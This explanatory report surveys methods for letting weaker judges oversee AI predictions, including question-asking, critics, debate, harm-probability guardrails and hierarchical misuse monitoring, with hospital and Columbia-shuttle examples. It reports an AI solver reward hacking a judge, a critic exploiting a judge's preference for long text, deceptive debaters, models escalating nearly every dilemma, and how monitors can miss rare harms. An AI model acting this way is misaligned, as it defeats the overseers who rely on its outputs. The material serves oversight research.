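None of these methods corrects a wrong prediction. If the predictor wrongly expects every patient who needs care to reply to the online message, the answers, objections and quotations will all repeat that mistake. Most of the experiments also use stories, mathematics or code instead of predicted outcomes, so their numbers may not apply to a guardrail.

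### Questions from the judge

A question is useful to a judge if the answer could change the verdict. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to ask such questions about everyday situations. They used Delphi, an earlier model that labels a short description of an action as good, acceptable or bad. Offering someone coffee is normally fine, but offering it to a toddler is not, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?"

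The training works as follows:

1. The model reads a situation and writes a question.
2. A second model imagines two answers, one that should strengthen the usual verdict and one that should weaken it.
3. Delphi judges the situation again with each answer added.
4. The question earns a higher reward the further apart Delphi's two sets of probabilities are.

People then assessed questions about 500 situations. For 44% of the trained model's questions, they could think of one answer that would support their own verdict and another that would reverse it. The figure was 37% for a method that always asked "why" and 34% for the same model without the reward training.

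Another method generated many questions and picked the one whose imagined answers diverged most. Answers to its questions flipped Delphi's verdict more often (33% against 25%), but people could think of answers in both directions for only 35% of the questions. Choosing questions by their effect on a flawed judge can therefore favour questions that matter to that judge but not to people. The experiment tested whether answers could change a verdict, but not whether the new verdicts were right.

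The reward does not depend on how likely each answer is. If 4% of hospital plans hide removals, a truthful answer about removals is worth 0.80 per plan, the loss caused by the missing detail. If only one plan in 10,000 hid them, the same question would be worth 0.002, although its two possible answers would be just as far apart. This matters when the judge can ask only a few questions. Pyatkin and colleagues stop after three questions because later ones become less relevant and more repetitive.

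Asking questions can help even when the answers are unreliable. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did unaided. But the model was not set up to mislead them.

In a setup called "consultancy", a single adviser argues for an answer and a judge questions the adviser. Researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that AI systems in use often have this structure, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

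In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran consultancies with people as both adviser and judge. The adviser had read a science-fiction story and could quote from it. The judge, who had not read the story, had to choose between two answers to a question about it. Judges were right 74% of the time, and in 52% of their errors the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) saw the same weakness with language models as advisers. Judges most often erred by failing to draw out the key quotations.

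A judge can't easily ask for a passage it doesn't know exists. The hospital judge would have to suspect removals before asking about them, and a broad question such as "Is the plan fair?" is likely to get a broad answer. A specific question such as "How many names leave the list without an operation?" is better, partly because software can check the number against the predicted record.

Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* proposes factored evaluation, a systematic way to reach such checkable questions. In its example, a judge has to decide whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp, could have worked. The judge sees two rival answers but hasn't read the article about the project. They ask subquestions, such as what the best argument for the first answer is, and new judges assess the replies by asking subquestions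 of their own, until a judge can settle a question directly. The talk presents the design without results, and someone still has to think of the right subquestions.

A judge also has to recognize when it needs more information. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tests whether language models make a decision themselves or escalate it to a person. On a set of ethical dilemmas, models escalated 68% to 100% of cases. Extra information made little difference for most of them. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, escalated 91.3% of cases without it and 93.4% with it. The paper treats this as appropriate caution about questions with no agreed answer. But a hospital judge that behaved this way would ask for help with nearly every plan, including those with complete descriptions.

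### A critic that has read the record

A critic can help a judge that doesn't know what to ask. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to find flaws in summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

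People listed as many flaws as they could in each summary, and some also saw eight critiques written by the model. In one group of summaries, the writer had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect. People found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. The writers judged about the same share of objections valid in both conditions (71% and 73%), so people were not simply accepting bad critiques. Objections about missing content increased the most, which is encouraging for detecting omissions, although most of the extra flaws were minor.

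If these detection rates applied to the hospital plans, with 4% of the plans hiding removals and no false alarms, the judge would average 0.16 per plan without checking, 0.38 with unaided checking, 0.52 with the critic, and 0.96 with full detail. A hospital judge that sees only the description would depend more on the critic than the people in the experiment did, because they could also read the original text.

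Saunders and colleagues also found that models were better at telling that a summary was flawed than at pointing out the flaw to a person, and they saw no clear sign that this gap was narrower in larger models. Developers could therefore ask the critic for a score as well as a list of objections. If it rates a description as probably flawed but names no flaw, they should look at the record more closely.

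The same model wrote and criticized many of the summaries. This gave the critic all the writer's information, but it could also give both the same blind spots. A writer that treats removing silent patients as routine data cleaning may not mention it, and a critic built from the same model may not object to the omission. The models that overlooked relevant features in unfamiliar moral stories would probably have similar trouble as critics. A critic from another developer might help if its blind spots are different.

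In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic improves a weaker judge's verdicts on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings and had no significant effect in the other two.

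The judge improved mostly by rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct ones it rejected hardly changed. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

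Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Their judge could also see the whole problem and test an objection against it. The hospital judge could test an objection only if the critic cited something checkable, such as the numbers of the closed records.

A critic trained with rewards for rejections may learn to object to everything. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. The solver earned r, the share of a weaker judge's votes that accepted the solution, and the critic earned 1 − r.

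Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was only slightly higher (74.7% against 72.6%), but its accuracy didn't drop as training continued. That stability is useful when developers have no correct answers to check against and can't tell when to stop training.

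But when Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. They think debate training probably produces this kind of exploitation by default. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but made the critiques somewhat less clear. In the hospital case, a critic that gained from every rejection might write persuasive objections to clean plans, and the hospital would lose the benefit of those plans.

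### Debate over evidence the judge can't see

In a debate, someone also has a reason to defend the good plans. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than either system, with each trying to win. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that honesty would be the best strategy.

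Suppose a predicted hospital record has 5,000 lines, only one of which is decisive, and the judge can read only six. Six lines chosen at random would include the decisive one about 0.1% of the time. A debater who opposes the plan and understands why that line matters would show it to the judge.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea with images of handwritten digits. They first trained a judge to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. Then two debaters, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image and took turns revealing real pixels. The judge saw only those pixels. The table shows how often the judge was right.

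| Who chose the pixels | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debaters, where any wrong digit counts as a win for the liar | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debaters, where the liar must name one false digit in advance | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The second row is the fairer comparison with random pixels, because the judge still chooses among all ten digits. In the third row, the judge compares only two, although the liar can pick whichever false digit works best. Committing to one answer makes lying harder because the liar can't change it in response to the honest debater's moves. A debater arguing about a hospital waiting list might likewise have to choose between "Nobody leaves the list without treatment" and "Those who leave no longer need treatment."

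The successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. Debaters could show only pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater could not prove that part of an 8 was missing. The hospital debate could have a similar problem. To show that the hospital never telephoned the silent patients, a debater needs something like a search of the predicted call log that finds no calls to them.

The reading experiments replaced the image with a story. Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and had language models argue for the right answer and a wrong one. Transcripts were at most 900 words long. Software marked each quotation that matched the story exactly, and the judge had instructions to trust only those.

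| What the judge received | Language-model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| Whole story | 92.5% | About 89%, in an earlier study |

Letting the human judge put questions to the debaters didn't improve accuracy, although it allowed the judge to raise whatever seemed most uncertain.

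Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win. This lowered the judge's accuracy when there was one adviser, much as searching for the best-looking hospital plan makes a judge more likely to approve a harmful one. Accuracy rose when there were two debaters, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the selection. Searching for persuasive text may therefore do less harm when both sides can do it.

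Both sides must be competent, however. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges were correct 84% of the time with two human debaters, compared with 74% with a single adviser. In 46% of the remaining errors, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser. Two copies of the same model might both overlook why a patient failed to answer an online message, and then neither would mention the reason, even if doing so would help it win.

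Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story to support the wrong answer. In the hospital case, software could check quotations against the predicted record.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. When the judge couldn't see the source article, debate usually beat both consultancy and answering without help, but the weakest judge did no better with debate than without help. Every judge did best when it read the article directly. A hospital judge should therefore probably read the full predicted record when it can, and debate makes more sense when the record is too long.

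On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues also let an adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. Judges found the adviser about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, they were much better at spotting a wrong choice, though slightly less likely to accept a right one.

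*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives a reason for the importance of hidden evidence. Let Y be the correct answer, X₀ what the judge already has, and M the debaters' messages. On the assumption that the judge's answer depends on information in the debate, debate can help only if

I(Y; M | X₀) > 0

The messages must contain information about the answer that the judge didn't already have. Opponents who care only about winning can end up sending messages that contain none, as in cheap talk. The paper reports fabricated evidence and overconfident claims in debates about detecting errors. In the reading experiments, verified quotations at least ensured that some of what the judge read came from the story.

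*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a large test without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose an answer before and after reading the arguments, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

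| Judge and format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement for people is encouraging, but they still scored not far above the 50% that guessing would give. They also started lower than the people who heard one adviser, so they had more room to improve. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. In most of the other settings, language-model judges showed no improvement comparable to that of people.

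Adding more language-model judges didn't reliably help either. When several judges of the same kind deliberated, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed on panels with different kinds of judges. For people, weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These mixed results fit a suggestion in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. Debate could help a judge that can check facts but doesn't know where to look, while a judge that readily accepts misleading evidence could do worse. If so, a debate format that works for people may not work for an automated guardrail, and developers would need to test it with the model that will do the judging.

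### Asking for the probability of a named harm

Developers can also ask the predictor about one harm instead of requesting a general description. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

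For the hospital, developers might ask, "If the hospital carries out this plan, what is the probability that anyone who needs an operation loses their place?" With the gains and losses used earlier, the guardrail should accept the plan only if the answer is below 1 in 21 (about 4.8%). The verdict then doesn't depend on whether a describer mentions the removals or makes them sound routine.

The answer may depend on which theory of the world the predictor uses. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) considers a set of theories that each give a probability of harm. Suppose three equally weighted theories of why patients don't reply put the risk at 1%, 2% and 9%. The guardrail would accept the plan if it used their average, 4%, but reject it if it used the highest figure, 9%. If one of the theories is correct, the highest figure can't understate the true risk, but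 using it may mean rejecting many good plans. In practice, these upper bounds on risk hold only with some probability, and raising that probability generally loosens them.

Some questions also rest on nearly impossible assumptions. If C is the assumed condition and H is the harm,

P(H | C) = P(H and C) / P(C)

When P(C) is close to zero, a tiny error in either probability can greatly change the answer, and when P(C) is exactly zero, the answer is undefined. A plan might depend on such an improbable condition, for example that every patient replies within a minute. The Scientist AI proposal suggests rejecting queries whose premises are too improbable, especially if harm could result.

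*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the theory further. The designer specifies a harmful event H, and the guardrail compares the odds of H if the system gives its answer with the odds if it withholds it. Applied to a hospital plan, with p as the probability of harm under the plan and p₀ the probability without it, the guardrail would block the plan if

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ α

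where α is the threshold. A rise from 1% to 4% gives a difference of 1.42, while a rise from 30% to 33% gives only 0.14, although both add three percentage points. A threshold between these figures would block the first plan and allow the second. The paper also warns that cases where doing nothing carries its own risk need separate analysis. Hospital plans are such a case, since patients may get worse while they wait.

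Zhao and colleagues found that several current models miss more of the risks that lie further ahead than of nearer ones, and the predictor in the kettle example identified the hazard but rated it too low. A poor judgment can therefore be hard to spot whether the prediction is given as a precise number or as a reassuring sentence.

Developers can test such numbers for familiar harms. If the predictor gives a 4% risk to each of 1,000 plans, about 40 should turn out to cause the harm. But the test requires someone to detect the harm afterwards. If nobody finds out that a removed patient still needed surgery, the test will count the plan as safe. A predictor might also learn to report what the records would show instead of what it predicts will happen, for the same reasons that latent knowledge is hard to elicit.

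The more basic limit is that an answer about one harm doesn't cover others. The hospital plan might keep every patient on the list but cancel their follow-up scans, and the predictor could truthfully say that the risk of a patient losing their place is near zero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* says that H doesn't need to be perfect for the paper's purposes, but its guarantees concern the event the designer specified. Asking "Will anything unacceptable happen?" would cover more, but the predictor would then have to decide what counts as unacceptable, which is the judge's job. A critic could suggest further harms to ask about, such as cancelled scans, if it recognizes them as harms.

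## What summaries leave out in practice

Care workers, doctors and company safety teams already use summaries written by language models. Most of these summaries describe past events, so researchers can compare them with the full record and see which facts they tend to omit. The comparison can't show how often a decision would have changed, because outside experiments such as those that gave judges partial records, hardly anyone decides the same case twice, once from the summary and once from the record.

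### Care and clinical records

Councils in England allocate care to older people according to need, and care workers rarely have time to read a file that may span decades. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether models summarize women's and men's needs in the same way. Rickman used social workers' descriptions of people receiving care from a London council, each 200 to 500 words long. Llama 3 made a copy of each description with the person's gender changed. Rickman kept 617 pairs that matched sentence by sentence apart from gendered words. Four models then summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

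Both versions of a portrait describe the same needs, so any consistent difference between their summaries comes from the summarizer. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences in tone, topics or vocabulary. Gemma, a Google model from 2024, used terms for physical health 5% more often for men and terms for mental health 8% more often. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. Some pairs of summaries differed much more than these averages.

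| Gemma on the man | Gemma on the woman with the same record | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "Subsequent health complications" | Abstraction |
| A "serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | Her "current situation and her healthcare needs" | Abstraction |
| "A complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" | Framing and omission |

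The differences could also have arisen if Gemma had invented illnesses for men. To check, Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a term was missing from the original. The differences therefore came mostly from Gemma leaving out women's conditions. Its summaries of women also began more often with phrases such as "The text describes", which use up space in a short summary and may account for some of the omissions.

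Gemma's summaries of women were more positive in tone. Where services go to those with the greatest need, a more positive summary could make someone less likely to receive care. A developer who measured only tone could miss this and conclude that the model favoured women. Rickman did not have social workers allocate care from the summaries, so the size of the effect on care is unknown. The results also may not apply to other models or tasks. Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized material from Wikipedia.

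The method could help test a describer because it doesn't require anyone to know the right verdict. Developers could change a detail of the predicted state that shouldn't matter, such as the patients' gender, and see whether the description of their needs changes. However, this would reveal only uneven omissions, so a describer that left out every patient's fractures would pass.

For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries that a model had produced inside a working hospital record system. Most of the feedback was positive. The inaccuracies they reported were again more often missing or confusing information than invented facts. They could report an omission only if they noticed it, so the true share of omissions may be higher. One invention changed a single word, describing the narrowing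 of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the notes had "moderate", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found both omissions and invented details in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but that doesn't rule out rare serious errors, which matter most to the hospital judge.

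Physicians also leave things out. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, raters scored notes from 1 to 5, and physicians' notes averaged 4.16 for completeness, against 4.00 for the model's. That gap was smaller than the gaps for readability (4.64 against 4.00) and correctness (4.90 against 4.52). But 8% of the completeness ratings for the model's notes were 2 out of 5, compared with 2% for the physicians' notes. Two describers can therefore have similar average scores even though one's descriptions are rated seriously incomplete four times as often.

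Published error rates are a poor guide to what a new system will do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that a review of 30 studies of medical summaries found fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 studies analysed the risk to patients. The same paper cites a comparison in which models' summaries matched those of medical experts in 45% of cases and beat them in 36%. A describer can therefore do well by ordinary quality standards before anyone has checked what its omissions might cause.

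### Research findings without their limits

A summary can also keep a finding but drop the conditions under which it holds. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three kinds of broad claim:

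- a statement about a whole group, with no indication of how many members it covers
- a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to do something.

One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo at two weekly doses over 26 weeks. It also reported that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide only as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

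The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of the summaries of them, contained at least one broad claim.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Three of these four models made more broad claims when the prompt told them not to introduce inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people find it harder to avoid thinking of something when told not to, but they didn't test this. Telling a describer to be accurate may therefore not make it keep qualifications. More specific measures may work better. They suggest requiring the past tense, and they found that the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower when they set the randomness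 of the model's output to zero.

Human experts were more careful than the models. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those written by specialists for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. These specialists write for other experts, though, and a university press office might have been less careful.

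The measure is strict enough to count a change from "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase", which few readers would act on, so 93% is not the share of LLaMA's summaries that would mislead someone. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't assess whether the broader claims were true. The newest models they tested date from early 2025. Models from late 2026 may behave differently, although most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones.

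A describer could make the same kind of error with a predicted outcome. Suppose the prediction is that 300 of the 400 patients who don't answer the hospital's message will have recovered and 100 will still need an operation. The describer might write "Patients who do not answer have recovered." People often accept such sentences as true despite some exceptions, as with "children like sweets", but here the verdict depends on the exceptions. The sentence is also harder to question than "some entries were reclassified" because it sounds like a definite fact.

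### Summaries of summaries

Some records are so long that one round of condensing isn't enough. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic monitors misuse of a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. The usual approach, training a classifier to score each interaction separately, may miss harms that nobody trained the classifier to recognize. It also misses harms that are only visible across many interactions. For example, a request to click a button might come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Distinguishing the two requires looking at many interactions together, and a model can't read that many in full at once.

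Anthropic's method condenses the material in two steps and then involves a person:

1. A model reduces each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. This interaction summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world results, and details such as the languages used.
2. A model reads a batch of interaction summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. This breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms, assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions.
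3. A reviewer reads the usage summary. If it points to misuse, the reviewer looks at the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The instructions list specific harms but also tell the model to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list. This is modest evidence that a model can apply a catch-all instruction at the end of a moral checklist, at least when the unlisted harm is as obvious as explosives.

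Anthropic staff compared interaction summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm, including those with minor deficiencies. Usage summaries were harder to assess because they contain more inference. Staff found them highly reliable in practice, but reviewers checked the original interactions only when a usage summary looked suspicious. This procedure exposes false alarms well, but it could miss a harmful user whose summaries all looked innocent.

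A summary of summaries can reveal a pattern only if the first summaries keep the harmless-looking details that make it up. Suppose a hospital plan leads 50 clinics to drop eight patients each and close their records. A describer that summarizes one clinic at a time might leave out the eight closed records as too minor. The final summary could not then show that 400 people had lost their places. To prevent this, developers could require every first-level summary to give the number of closed records, however small.

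Citations let a reader check what a summary contains, but they don't lead the reader to facts it leaves out. Random samples can reveal omissions if the omitted facts are common. Any sample from a click farm would probably expose it, since nearly every interaction is part of the fraud. But if only three of a user's 300 interactions were harmful, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 19% of the time.

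### How a damage prediction reached NASA's managers

In January 2003, about 81 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Columbia broke up as it returned on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers predicted the damage during the flight and what their managers learned about their prediction.

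The engineers used Crater, a mathematical model that estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium beneath to extreme heat during the return. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in tests and didn't account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. But those tests had used pieces of no more than 3 cubic inches, and the engineers thought the foam was up to 640 times larger (the board later put the figure at 400), so nobody knew how accurate Crater was for a piece that size.

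The engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit to find out where the foam had hit, but three separate requests produced none. On the morning of 24 January they presented their analysis to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the mission. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, that briefing took 40 minutes. An hour after the briefing began, McCormack joined a meeting of the Mission Management Team, which spent about three minutes on the analysis. He summarized it aloud, without the slides, and Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, restated his conclusion.

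| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Crater's result | Damage deeper than the tile |
| Engineers' slide about the tests | A title that called the model's results conservative, with the difference in size at the bottom |
| Engineers' briefing | No danger to the flight shown, but great uncertainty about where the foam hit and a strike far larger than any in the tests |
| McCormack's spoken summary | Possibly significant tile damage but no burn-through, with "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris's size, location and angle |
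| Ham's restatement | No burn-through, so only a repair job after landing |
| Official minutes | No mention of the strike |

The slide is mostly a case of framing. Its title was "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which suggests that the real damage would be milder than predicted. The statement that the flight was "significantly outside of test database" appeared in the last lines, along with the two volumes, 1,920 cubic inches for the flight and 3 for the tests. A reader had every fact needed to doubt the title, but had to compare the numbers and work out what they implied. McCormack's summary then omitted the comparison with the tests. He mentioned uncertainty, but a listener couldn't tell from this that the model itself might not apply.

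The accident was partly due to prediction error, since the engineers wrongly concluded that the foam had not caused fatal damage. They had also considered the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, where the fatal hole turned out to be. A similar model, based on tests with ice, indicated that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and in one of their scenarios the foam struck at 21 degrees. They reasoned that the foam would not break through because it is less dense than ice. The briefings then concentrated on the tiles.

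A description of a wrong prediction can still include signs that the prediction is unreliable, and a judge can use them to ask for more evidence before accepting the outcome. Suppose developers have tested a hospital predictor only on plans that removed up to ten patients. The description of a plan that removes 400 should mention this testing limit, even if the predictor predicts no harm.

### How much the slides mattered

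The board held that condensing an engineering analysis to fit a slide inevitably loses information. It could easily see how a senior manager might read this slide and not realize that lives were at risk. It considered NASA's habit of using slides instead of technical papers an example of poor technical communication. But it also named causes that had little to do with slides. Managers began the mission believing that foam strikes were not dangerous, and a trusted colleague reassured them of this before anyone had done the analysis. They then expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule was to prove it safe. The board believed that NASA's culture and structure contributed as much to the accident as the foam did.

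The board's report reproduces Edward Tufte's analysis of the slide. Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of information, counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", whose meanings ranged from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone on board. He proposed a title stating that the test data showed the "irrelevance" of the models. Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* reports his view that the presentation hid the engineers' lack of knowledge and wrongly reassured officials.

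Tufte also drew a much broader conclusion about the software. In *PowerPoint does rocket science and better techniques for technical reports*, he writes that both the board and a second review group in 2005 found PowerPoint unsuitable for engineering reports. In *Big Brother speaks*, he answers the objection that software is only a tool by calling the shuttle investigations a "natural experiment". He argues that bad users or trivial content can't explain the poor results, because the presenters were NASA engineers and the subject was rocket science. The expert reviewers' preference for technical papers deserves some weight. But nobody gave one group of managers the slides and a similar group a paper about the same strike, so the investigations can't isolate the software's effect.

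Design Observer (2003) remarked that Tufte, who had made his name by analysing the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, was again blaming bad information design for a disaster. IEEE ProComm's *Engineering by PowerPoint* argues that the medium need not determine the message, since a careful presenter can make slides that show the data clearly. McCormack's spoken summary supports this objection, because he used no slides and left out more of the engineers' doubts than the slide did.

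*The Columbia evidence* seems to overstate the slide's role in calling it pivotal to the executives' failure to grasp the danger. McCormack didn't show the slide at the meeting, though some managers may have seen it, since Tufte notes that staff also emailed the slides around. Before anyone at the meeting discussed the analysis, another official reported telling the crew that there were "no concerns". The slide also dealt with tiles, so even a clear version would not have described the damage that destroyed the shuttle.

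A plain statement that the strike was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests might still have persuaded the managers to get photographs. The board's account gives some reason to doubt this, since managers had already seen the video of the strike and estimates of the foam's size without becoming more concerned. The photographs would also have had to show the hole, and NASA would have needed time to act. NASA later judged that a second shuttle, Atlantis, could have reached the crew before their air-cleaning canisters ran out. But that plan assumed that astronauts found the damage on a spacewalk on day five of the flight and started saving supplies soon afterwards, and McCormack didn't give his summary until day nine.
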